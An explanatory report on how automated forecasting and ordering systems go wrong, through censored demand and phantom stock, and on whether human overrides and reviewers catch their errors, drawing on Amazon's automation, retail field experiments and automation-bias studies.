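In the soup example, every forecast of 60 cartons or fewer is stable. A shop that stocks ten cartons sells ten every week, so its forecast of ten is never wrong. *Performative Prediction* proves that retraining converges on a stable forecast if the data respond weakly enough to the forecast and the error measure is well behaved. The soup example meets these conditions between 60 and 100 cartons, because cutting the stock by three cartons cuts average recorded sales by only two. Convergence might reassure a manager, but here it means that the stock settles at 60.

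A forecast of 60 is optimal in this theory, since no forecast can have a measured error below zero. The problem is that the measure leaves out the lost customers. Even when the measure leaves nothing out, a stable forecast can be less accurate than another forecast. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the chance is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it makes the true chance exactly 75%. But a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188). It overstates the true chance, which is then about 77%, but it also makes the coin more predictable.

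*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proved that a stable forecast can be the worst one available. In its example, a model has a single setting, θ, and its loss (the penalty for error) is θ²/2 − θz, where z is the data. Suppose the data respond to the model so that z = 0.75θ. An analyst who treats the data as fixed minimises the loss by setting θ equal to z, which is three quarters of the old θ. Repeated retraining therefore shrinks θ towards zero, the stable point. But the true loss, which includes the data's response, is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −θ²/4, and this is highest at zero. Each round of retraining increases the true loss, even though it minimises the loss on the current data.

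Miller and colleagues chose this problem to make a point, and few real forecasts will perform so badly. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal forecasts are close to each other when the forecast has little influence on the data and the loss meets certain conditions. A weather forecast does not change the weather, so a meteorologist can safely judge it by its record. An order strongly influences sales because it sets an upper limit on them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that cannot be shown to be suboptimal from the data it helps produce. The shop could order 60 cartons a week for ten years without finding any evidence in its sales figures that 60 is the wrong number.

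### Phantom stock

With phantom stock, the forecast may be accurate, but the recorded count of what is on the shelf is wrong. Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, simulated an item that sells about ten units a day and takes three days to arrive. The store orders 50 more whenever its recorded stock, including units already on order, falls to 41. Suppose shoplifters have taken 45 units since the last count and customers have just bought the last real one. The shelf is empty, but the record still shows 45 units, which is above 41, so the system places no order. The store can't sell any units from an empty shelf, so the record stays at 45 and the system orders nothing until somebody checks the shelf.

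Shortages start well before the system stops ordering. Of the 41 units at the reorder point, 30 cover expected demand during delivery and 11 are safety stock. If one unit is stolen every ten days, the record is 11 units too high after about 110 days. The safety stock is then gone, and orders tend to come too late. By the end of the year, the system may not reorder until only about five units remain, so the shelf is empty for two or three days before each delivery. In Kang and Gershwin's simulation, theft at this rate, equal to 1% of demand, left 17% of demand unmet over the year, and theft equal to 2.4% left more than half unmet.

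Faster delivery makes the problem worse because a store with faster delivery normally keeps less safety stock. When the simulated supplier delivered instantly, the same 1% loss left three quarters of demand unmet. A company that speeds up its supply chain to save money therefore depends more on an accurate count.

Stock records are often wrong. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, compared nearly 370,000 records with physical stock counts in 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate. The average difference was five units, or 35% of the average number on the shelf. Differences between stores accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in these errors, so a few badly run stores do not explain the result.

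Some of the 65% of records that were wrong were too low rather than too high, and many of the errors were too small to stop an order. DeHoratius and Raman estimated by simulation that frozen ordering lost about 1% of sales, which they thought was an underestimate. Kang and Gershwin's simulation gave a much higher figure, 17%, but it followed a single item that lost stock steadily for a year while nobody corrected the record.

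*Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) found that in 11 British supermarkets, 39.4% of records overstated the stock, 25.3% understated it and the rest were right. The researchers then matched two stores and tossed a coin to decide which would get an extra count of everything it sold. Over the next two months, sales fell in both stores, but they fell less in the one with the extra count, a difference of about 11%.

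Rekik and colleagues attribute the whole gain to items whose records had overstated the stock, as the phantom stock explanation predicts. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because their regression compares those items with others in the same store after the count, without adjusting for how well each had sold before. Items with higher sales also tended to have more overstated records, which could account for some of the difference. With only two stores, a local event such as roadworks near one of them could also affect the overall figure. The study makes it plausible that supermarkets lose a noticeable share of sales to phantom stock, but 11% is a rough estimate.

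### How companies correct these errors

Companies have ways to deal with both problems. Airlines typically adjust their sales records to estimate the demand they missed, a practice they call unconstraining. *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization* (Van Ryzin and McGill, 2000) already treated forecasting with this correction as the traditional method.

A shop can avoid much of the trouble just by recording which weeks it sells out. At 60 cartons, the soup sells out every week, which is a sign that the stock may be too low. The shop could add two cartons after each week it sells out and remove one after any other week. Starting from 60, this rule would tend to bring the stock to somewhere between 100 and 140 without any forecast. Van Ryzin and McGill proved that a similar rule for airline seats converges on the best protection levels. But the simulation by Kleywegt and colleagues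 in which the protection level fell to its worst value also used a step-by-step adjustment. Such a rule can work when some customers go unrecorded and still fail when customers switch between fares. Eijken tested a seat-allocation method designed to allow for switching, and it reduced the spiral but did not eliminate it.

The amount of demand a shop has missed is harder to estimate, because a run of weeks that sell out at 60 cartons produces the same sales record whether customers wanted 100 or 1,000. The forecaster has to assume how demand is distributed, or the shop can overstock a random sample of items to find out.

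These corrections can fail when there is phantom stock, because they require a record of when the shelf was empty. If the record shows 45 units while the shelf is empty, the system will not mark the item as sold out, and it will treat a week without sales as a lack of demand. The forecast then falls, and the retailer may stop stocking an item that customers were looking for.

One remedy that Kang and Gershwin tested is to reset the stock record to zero after a day without sales. This suits their item, which has less than a one-in-a-million chance of a day with no demand. It would be a poor rule for an item that sells on only about one day in ten even when it is in stock. *Retail Inventory Management When Records Are Inaccurate* describes a more flexible method, which replaces the single recorded number with a probability for each possible stock level and updates those probabilities after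 every sale or delivery. During a long run without sales, the estimated probability of an empty shelf rises, and the system can then order more stock or request a count. Many retailers just count more often. The supermarket chain in Rekik and colleagues' study hires an outside company to count each store up to four times a year.

Companies still need such records when they use better forecasting software. A more powerful model trained only on the soup's sales would still learn to predict 60, and would do so more quickly. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a statement by operations researchers and practitioners, argues that companies should use knowledge of how supply chains work to decide what data to collect for their models, including data on the stock on hand.

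### Errors that stay silent and errors that do not

An error tends to stay hidden when the decision based on it prevents the company from collecting evidence against it. Errors with visible results, such as unsold goods or a late delivery, are easier to find.

| Error | Evidence it leaves | Likely to stay silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast too low in a shop | Sold-out shelves, but no record of most lost customers | Yes, unless the shop tracks when it sells out |
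| Demand forecast too high | Leftover or surplus stock | No |
| Stock record too high | A run of days without sales | Yes, especially for slow sellers |
| Stock record too low | More goods in the storeroom than on record | Only until staff notice the surplus or count it |
| Customers' willingness to switch fares ignored | Falling revenue that looks like weak demand | Partly |
| Delivery time set too short | Delivery dates later than the system expects | No, if anyone compares the dates |

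The soup system can correct only one of the first two errors. If it starts at 140 cartons, the leftovers show that the forecast is too high, and the system cuts the stock to 100 in the next quarter. It then keeps cutting, because once the stock is too low, there are no sales figures that would lead the system to raise it again.

Whether an error stays hidden also depends on whom it affects. Unlike factory workers who run out of bolts, a shopper who finds no soup usually buys something else and tells nobody. Regular customers may complain, and a shop assistant who hears the same question every Saturday will know that the forecast is too low, but this helps only if the assistant can reach whoever approves the orders. People can also overlook visible evidence, as Ackoff's division did with its surplus parts for about a year.

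## Who overrides automated ordering systems, and with what result

A shop assistant may know that the soup forecast is too low, but the order won't change unless somebody overrides the system. Employers can make overriding easy or difficult. Amazon made it steadily more difficult over several years, and former employees have described the stages.

### How Amazon's buyers lost the final word

In the early 2010s, Amazon employed buyers called vendor managers to keep its warehouses stocked. A vendor manager for detergent would estimate how much each warehouse needed, agree a price with the manufacturer and place the order. *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt in TheWrap from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, reports that senior leaders began to ask in 2012 whether people needed to do this work. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director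 of machine learning, led a team that set out to automate it. Employees called the effort Project Yoda.

Textbook forecasting methods worked for products that sold in volume but failed for those that sold only occasionally. Herbrich recalled that they worked for perhaps 1,000 products, at a time when Amazon had 20 million. His team tried new formulas and tested each one by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of Amazon's staff. When the forecasts were good enough, Amazon began displaying them in the software that vendor managers used every day. The vendor managers could still order what they liked, so they kept de facto control as long as they were willing to depart from the forecast.

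In 2015 the project became Hands off the Wheel, and leaders set high targets for the share of retail employees' actions to be automated. Overriding the software was easy at first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a 2018 Bloomberg report. For example, if a brand told Amazon about a coming advertising campaign, a manager could raise the order to meet demand that the algorithm had not forecast. Later, anyone who overrode the software had to justify doing so, and the pressure to automate made people reluctant to try. Some changes also needed approval from a category manager, a senior executive.

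Buyers could thus still object, but doing so took more effort. Suppose a buyer hears about a promotion, and a larger order would earn Amazon an extra $200. If changing the order takes a minute, she will probably do it. If she has to write a justification and wait for an executive to read it, she may let the original order stand, and there will be no record that she thought it was too small.

She would also have had less time for each product. Herbrich told Kantrowitz that a vendor manager once handled a few hundred products and now handled between 10,000 and 100,000, though an Amazon spokesperson said he had meant these numbers only as an example. With 10,000 products and a 40-hour week, a buyer who does nothing else has about 14 seconds a week for each. In another excerpt in TheWrap, a former vendor manager says that some categories went from twelve people to three in two years. By then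 Amazon depended on the software, because it could hardly have gone back to ordering by hand.

Most of this testimony comes from former employees, including Herbrich, who built the system. It doesn't compare stock or profits before and after the change. But some of the people who lost control also thought the software was good. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, said management took away decisions she considered a buyer's job, but she also told Bloomberg that the software was "a better model".

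### An open policy and a hidden fault

Amazon's leaders almost certainly knew that software was taking over, since they had chosen the policy and set targets for it. When an employee asked at a meeting whether the staff were working themselves out of a job, the presenter eventually agreed that people would be less involved. The leaders may even have gained control, by Chin and colleagues' definition, because they could now pursue one goal across the whole retail business without relying on each buyer's judgement. The buyers lost de facto control, and also some formal control when some changes began to need a category manager's approval.

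At one point Amazon's system was making wrong forecasts for some basic fashion products, including white socks. Herbrich could not believe that white socks were hard to forecast, so he ordered a review of the system's inputs. The review found that Amazon had 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings or unusual spellings of the same colours. After staff standardised the colours, the forecasts returned to normal.

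Kantrowitz does not explain how the categories caused the damage, but they could easily have split up the sales history. Suppose customers buy 1,000 pairs of white socks a week, and the records divide these sales equally among 50 spellings of "white". If customers buy independently of each other, total sales typically vary by about 3% from week to week, while sales under each spelling vary by about 22%. One steady seller then looks like 50 low-volume products with unpredictable sales, and the textbook methods had failed on low-volume products.

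Herbrich noticed the fault because he had a firm idea of what a sock forecast should look like, and he had the authority to order a review. The same categories may well have distorted forecasts for other clothes, but nobody would have found a poor forecast for purple raincoats surprising. Overriding the forecast would not have helped much either, because a buyer who raised one week's sock order would have left all 58,000 categories in place.

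According to Herbrich, vendor managers now spend less time choosing quantities and more time working out which inputs are wrong. This is harder in one respect, because they have to know what the system assumes. Amazon has also lost a way to check the system. Herbrich's team could compare its formulas with human buyers' orders because people were still placing them. Once software places nearly all orders, the company can still measure its forecast errors, but it has no recent human orders for judging whether a buyer would have done better.

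### Managers who kept overriding

The software has met more resistance in Amazon's warehouses. The company has been testing Full Facility Load Balancing, a program that checks staffing every few minutes and recommends moving workers between parts of a warehouse. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), which summarises reporting by Business Insider, says planning documents estimated potential savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Managers ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to turn off the automatic controls. A Chinese summary of the same reporting, IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), adds that some warehouses hid extra hours by editing time records.

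Some managers objected that the program lacked information they had. It reacted to a brief dip in the number of packages by recommending fewer staff, and one manager doubted that it accounted for differences in workers' strength and speed. But managers also had an interest in keeping workers in their own areas. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* mentions their worry that having too few would hurt their area's productivity. A manager who keeps spare workers protects that area's results, even if packages are piling up elsewhere in the building. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate favours projects that benefit him, and here the person with the right to override may do the same.

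In its planning documents, Amazon treated the overrides as a reason for stricter control. One document stated, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," and the company's measures of success for the year included fewer manual changes to staffing. Amazon replied that the premise of the story was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of American sites to give managers better information, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document.

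Amazon is right that the managers' comments are a poor sample. They come from a handful of people in a chat channel for feedback on the trial, so complaints were to be expected. The planning documents are better evidence of what Amazon intended, though plans can change. Managers still had considerable de facto control, at least during the trial. When one of them asked for enforcement to stop and promised to explain later, a product manager turned it off within minutes. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon had recently increased human involvement elsewhere in the company, after outages of its retail website in March.

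Warehouse managers may have resisted more than buyers because they saw the program's mistakes sooner, which would encourage the algorithm aversion found in laboratory studies. A manager can see within minutes that an area is short of workers, while a buyer may learn only weeks later that an order was too small. However, Amazon's buyers were also free to override at first, so the warehouses may be at an earlier stage of the same process.

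### Planners who change most forecasts

Amazon's wish for fewer overrides would make sense if most of them did harm. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where a program made the initial forecast and planners could adjust it. According to Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, the companies were a retailer, a food company, a pharmaceutical company and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain. Planners adjusted 75% of forecasts overall, 91% at the food company and only about 8% at the retailer. (The overall figure must give the retailer little weight, because a plain average of the four companies could not reach 75%.)

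Adjustments to forecasts are easier to judge than changes to orders, because researchers can compare both the original and the adjusted forecast with what happened. At the three companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points, a modest improvement for the time they took. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, taking about 80 hours of managers' time.

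Planners' large adjustments to forecasts tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because planners will look foolish if a large change goes wrong, so they make one only when they have good information. Planners seemed to make some of the small changes only to show that they were still doing their job.

Downward adjustments were also much more useful than upward ones. More than a third of upward adjustments at the three companies were in the wrong direction, so the outcome was below the program's original forecast. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by over 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

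The researchers' error measure could explain part of this gap. Percentage errors can be larger for forecasts that are too high than for those that are too low. If 100 units sell, a forecast of 300 is 200% too high, but a forecast of zero is only 100% too low. Censored demand can also make a downward adjustment look accurate, as it did with the soup shop's forecasts, though a manufacturer that records orders it could not fill would avoid this problem. But neither effect explains why so many upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, so optimism probably contributed too.

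At the retailer, upward adjustments appeared to make the forecasts much worse, raising the average error from 32% to 65%. But the planners were often estimating a level of demand that customers were unlikely to exceed, so that the shops would not run out. They called this a forecast without saying that it included a safety margin. Suppose the program expects sales of 500 and a planner enters 550 to be safe. If the ordering system treats 550 as expected demand and adds its own safety stock, the company pays for protection twice.

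The retailer's four planners probably adjusted so few of their forecasts because they lacked time. They had over 26,000 to review each week, which left about 22 seconds per forecast if each planner worked 40 hours. Fildes and Goodwin also heard from a consultant that review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts that come up early, because people tire and approve the later ones with little scrutiny.

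### When merchants' changes pay

Store managers also often change automated orders, according to van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), cited in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022). For instance, a manager might bring Saturday's delivery forward to Thursday because staff are too busy to fill shelves at the weekend. This could make the stock figures look worse but still be sensible if the system doesn't account for the store's labour costs.

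When somebody changes an order, the company never sees what the original order would have earned. IT之家 reports that one of Amazon's planning documents argued for enforcing the algorithm's recommendations on the grounds that Amazon could not really measure its accuracy otherwise. The argument has some merit, but a company can measure accuracy without enforcing the recommendations everywhere.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a car parts retailer whose software flagged products for removal from particular stores. The retailer's buyers, called merchants, could overrule the software and keep the products. The experiment covered about 4,400 products and 2,800 stores. The company followed the software in a random 15% of the stores concerned and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides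 reduced profitability by 5.77%.

The merchants did better than the software on products with growing sales and worse on mature and declining ones. Their advantage on a growing product was larger than the software's advantage on an older one, so they seem to have lost overall because far more of the products were old. The software has little sales history to use for a growing product, while a merchant may know that a popular car is just reaching the age when the part wears out. For an old product, the software has years of sales data, and the merchant may be reluctant to give up on the product.

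Five years later a similar experiment had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) studied a chain of spare-parts stores whose merchants could change the forecast that an algorithm then used to set stock levels. The merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving everything to the algorithm.

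The two experiments did not directly test whether people should correct a system's inputs and leave its outputs alone, as Herbrich said Amazon's vendor managers now do. Neither gave some merchants control of the inputs and others control of the outputs. The experiments also differed in the products they covered, since the first concerned products the software had already selected for removal and the second a much wider range.

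In the second experiment, about two thirds of the gains came from the tenth of products that had earned the most the year before, and nearly all came from the top fifth, according to Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix, which covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The merchants' changes reduced profit in several of the less profitable tenths. Merchants may take more care over products that earn more, or they may hear more about them from suppliers.

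The appendix also sets out how good a change has to be to improve a forecast. Let ε be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus true demand) and η the amount that the merchant adds. The error is now ε + η, and its variance is:

variance of new error = σ²(ε) + σ²(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The second term is the noise that the merchant's changes add. The third is negative if the merchant tends to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high. The changes therefore reduce the variance only if the covariance is below −½σ²(η). For example, if the algorithm's forecast is 20 units too low, adding 30 improves it, since it is then only 10 too high. Adding 50 makes it worse, since it is then 30 too high, even though the merchant was right about the direction.

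In the experiment, the merchants' changes added a variance of 2,361, and their covariance with the algorithm's errors was −2,065. The covariance counts twice, so the net effect on the variance of the forecast errors was 2,361 − 4,130, or about −1,770. The merchants' knowledge therefore more than made up for the noise they added. For established products as a whole, their changes made the forecasts no more accurate on average, but still raised profit on the high-margin ones. This is possible because an error of ten units costs much more on a part that earns $50 than on one that earns $2.

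Chen and colleagues give a more general account of when human intervention helps. In their model, a person sets an upper limit, and the decision is either that limit or the algorithm's recommendation, whichever is lower. If a petrol station's software recommends $5.10 a gallon but the manager won't go above $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80, the price is $5.00. The paper shows that such a limit usually adds nothing if the algorithm gets closer to the best decision as it receives more data. The limit can help, even with plenty of data, if the algorithm leaves out an important factor such as competitors' prices, uses the wrong model of demand or learns from corrupted data.

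This fits the mixed results fairly well. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment by Liu and colleagues in which an algorithm ran out of products less often than human buyers and held less stock. But if Amazon's algorithm had no data on an advertising campaign, even a long sales history would not have revealed the campaign.

There is less evidence about newer AI systems. In September 2026 the department store Macy's said it was moving an AI forecasting tool for restocking from a pilot to a wider rollout, which it hopes will keep more products in stock and make inventory management more efficient (Stroh, 2026, *Macy’s rolls out AI inventory replenishment tool*). To judge its planners' role, one would also need to know how often they change the tool's forecasts and whether their changes help.

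### Correcting cases without finding the fault

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what people do when corrupted data leads to bad advice. The county's call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016, a program began showing them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records, that estimated the risk to the children. The program flagged the highest-risk cases, and workers who chose not to investigate one needed a supervisor's approval.

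Some scores were wrong because the database sometimes returned zeros instead of the correct values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the program was introduced.

After the program arrived, the workers still investigated about 45% of cases, but they shifted towards those with higher scores. Among cases that belonged in the flagged group, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

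Workers also resisted many of the wrong scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The outcomes suggest they judged well. More than half of the investigated cases with understated scores led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

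Workers were less successful when the program wrongly flagged a case. They still investigated 57% of wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. They were more willing to override a flag when it was wrong, even though this meant going to a supervisor. Some of the families investigated after a wrong flag may have needed an investigation anyway, since most wrong scores were close to the correct ones.

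De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard the caller and could look up the family's records directly, including information the program had read as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. It is unclear whether newer staff, who have always had a score, would do as well. A buyer with 14 seconds per product is in a weaker position than either group.

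As far as De-Arteaga and colleagues could tell, the workers did not find the fault itself. Each would have seen a score that seemed too low for a particular family and acted on other information. That protected the family but did not correct the next score. A supervisor could have taken these overrides for ordinary disagreements with a program that nobody expected to be right every time. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have spotted the fault if the program had displayed the data behind each score. They add that the display might instead have encouraged workers to trust it and stop checking the original records.

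The study was observational, and the fault did not affect cases at random. The recalculated score is also only an estimate of the risk, though a better one. Still, the study involved trained staff making real decisions, and an experiment would have meant giving them wrong scores on purpose, which would have been unethical.

### What an override rate can show

Companies can easily count overrides, and a low count may look like a sign that the system works well. But the count depends on the staff as well as the system. Let p be the share of proposals that are faulty, h the share of faulty proposals that staff change, and f the share of sound proposals that they change unnecessarily. Then:

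override rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

The company observes only the rate on the left, and many combinations of the other three numbers can produce it. Suppose two warehouses each receive 1,000 proposed orders a week.

| | Good system, attentive staff | Poor system, inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals | 20 | 200 |
| Faulty proposals that staff change | 18 | 18 |
| Sound proposals that staff change | 2 | 2 |
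| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty orders that go through | 2 | 182 |

A manager could tell the warehouses apart by checking orders that staff accepted. In a random sample of 50 from each, she would expect to find about nine faulty orders in the second warehouse and probably none in the first. Reviewing the overrides would not help, because 18 of the 20 in each warehouse are justified.

A low override rate can also have causes unrelated to the system's quality or how carefully people review its proposals. The British retailer's planners adjusted few forecasts because they had so many to get through. Amazon's buyers had to justify their changes, and some needed an executive's approval. When a company sets a target of fewer overrides, as Amazon did for its warehouses in planning documents, the rate partly measures how well people comply.

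High override rates are also hard to interpret. The food company's planners changed 91% of their forecasts, but at least some of the changes across the companies were small adjustments of little value. In the 2025 experiment, merchants changed the forecasts for 73% of the high-margin products from large suppliers and 72% of the low-margin ones. Kesavan and colleagues found that the changes raised profit on the high-margin products but made no clear difference to the rest.

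A company can at least use differences in override rates to decide where to look. If two buyers receive similar proposals and one changes 10% of them while the other changes none, they probably have different information or give the proposals different amounts of attention. To find out which buyer makes it more money, the company would need to know what happens when it leaves the proposals unchanged. The car-parts retailer in the 2020 experiment could measure the financial effect of its merchants' overrides because it had ignored them in 15% of the stores.

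## Experiments on whether people catch bad advice

In an experiment, researchers can count how many faults people catch because they plant the faults themselves. This is harder to measure in a company, which seldom knows which of the proposals its staff approved were faulty.

### Missed problems and wrong instructions

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a supplier goes bankrupt, the ordering program gives no warning, and the buyer keeps approving orders from that supplier. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction despite available information that contradicts it. For example, the program recommends ordering 500 more umbrellas, and the buyer approves the order even though the storeroom is full of them.

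*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer aid in a simulated flight task. Skitka describes the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. They also had to press the right button at 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

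Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, and only one never followed any. Too much faith in the aid doesn't explain this well, because students thought it was right a little over 80% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists other possible causes, including a preference for the least mental effort and a tendency to work less hard when sharing a task, even with a computer.

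Over all 100 events in the 1999 paper's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 on average and students without it to 83.7. The abstract's claim that students without the aid did better is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about 6 fewer correct responses on those events and about 11 more on the other 88. At those rates, the aid would have reduced the total number of correct responses only if it had failed on more than a fifth of events, assuming that students would have treated a less reliable aid in the same way.

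Professional pilots made similar errors. In another simulation, described in Aviation Today, a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found, in *Automation Bias*, that pilots tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there. If a company asks its buyers how they check orders, their answers may therefore be sincere but wrong.

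Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is weaker evidence that accountability helps than an experimental effect would be, because careful people may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

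### Recruiters with better and worse AI

People might also check a system's advice less as the system improves. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who each spent about an hour judging the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. He built the applications from an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was almost always right, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and could practise with it before the 32 applications that counted.

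Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with 19 seconds for those with the 85% AI. They also followed its recommendations less often, 53% of the time compared with 74%. Recruiters with no AI spent only 20 seconds, so the 85% AI did not clearly reduce effort, and the 75% AI may have increased it.

The extra effort had little clear effect on accuracy. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI. The one-point difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point score that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, those with the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher than those with the 85% AI, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

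Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations. He also doubts that the difference between the groups would replicate, partly because the instructions describing the two AIs differed slightly in wording as well as in numbers. Even recruiters who had been told, correctly, that their AI was right more than 99% of the time rejected about 15% of its recommendations. The experiment is famous for showing over-reliance, but under-reliance reduced the recruiters' accuracy more.

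Dell'Acqua's mathematical model explains how better AI could still lead to worse decisions. A recruiter can either make the effort to check an applicant, which gives her the right answer for certain, or follow the AI. She checks only if the AI's output leaves her with a probability between C and 1 − C that the applicant is good, where C is the risk of error she would accept to avoid checking. If C is 10%, she checks when the probability is between 10% and 90%. A more accurate AI puts more applicants outside that range, so she checks fewer of them and some errors get through. The model assumes that checking always works. That assumption fits a buyer who can settle a doubt by phoning the supplier better than it fits these recruiters, who were wrong more than a quarter of the time on their own.

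### Rejecting good advice

Research on algorithm aversion began from the opposite concern, that people reject advice they should take. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015 and found the effect in experiments. Feddersen reviews possible reasons for it in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024). People may have expected too much of the algorithm at first, or doubt that it can learn from its mistakes.

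People may also care less about the size of an error than about being exactly right. Feddersen cites experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti in which people preferred human judgements, which varied widely, to algorithmic ones, which varied less and were more accurate. Suppose a program's forecast is always wrong by 10 units, while a buyer's is exactly right half the time and wrong by 24 units the other half. The program's average error is 10 units and the buyer's is 12. But if an error of 24 feels only a little worse than an error of 10, the buyer's forecasts will seem better.

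In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described what they called algorithm appreciation. As *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) summarises the finding, people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks. This is compatible with algorithm aversion, since someone can welcome a program's advice at first and stop trusting it after a bad forecast.

Calling a system AI seems to make people react more strongly when it performs poorly. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a summary from the University of Arkansas, reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching from a traditional forecasting model to an AI one. People lowered forecasts that had been running too high and raised those that had been running too low. They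 made larger corrections when an AI system had performed poorly than when a traditional model had performed equally poorly. McKinley and colleagues think this happens because people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails.

The laboratory experiments are better evidence about the effect of a forecast's name than the retailer's records, because the retailer changed both the name and the forecasting method. Larger corrections are also not always better. If demand was low last week only because it rained, a planner who cuts next week's forecast will make it worse. But these results are evidence against the idea that people accept whatever an AI forecasts, at least once they know it has been wrong.

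### Generative AI and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They tested for it in three experiments, in which 1,372 people answered seven puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. In a puzzle of the same type, a coat and a scarf cost $110 together, and the coat costs $100 more than the scarf. The scarf costs $5, but many people first think it costs $10, which would make the coat $110 and the total $120.

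In the first experiment, 238 people could consult ChatGPT as they worked and 121 could not. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the questions. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time.

The 80% figure overstates how gullible people were, because many of them would have given the tempting answer anyway. The effect on accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, so access to a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If all of that drop came from the 53% of questions on which they consulted it, the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 27% of those questions,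 which is still a large effect.

Since the chatbot was right about half the time, people who had it got slightly more right overall, about 51%. Their confidence rose from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, more than their accuracy did. Researchers led by Aalto University found similar overconfidence. In their first study, 246 Americans used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from a law school entrance test, according to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*. Participants overestimated how well they had done, and Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that those who knew more about AI were more overconfident.

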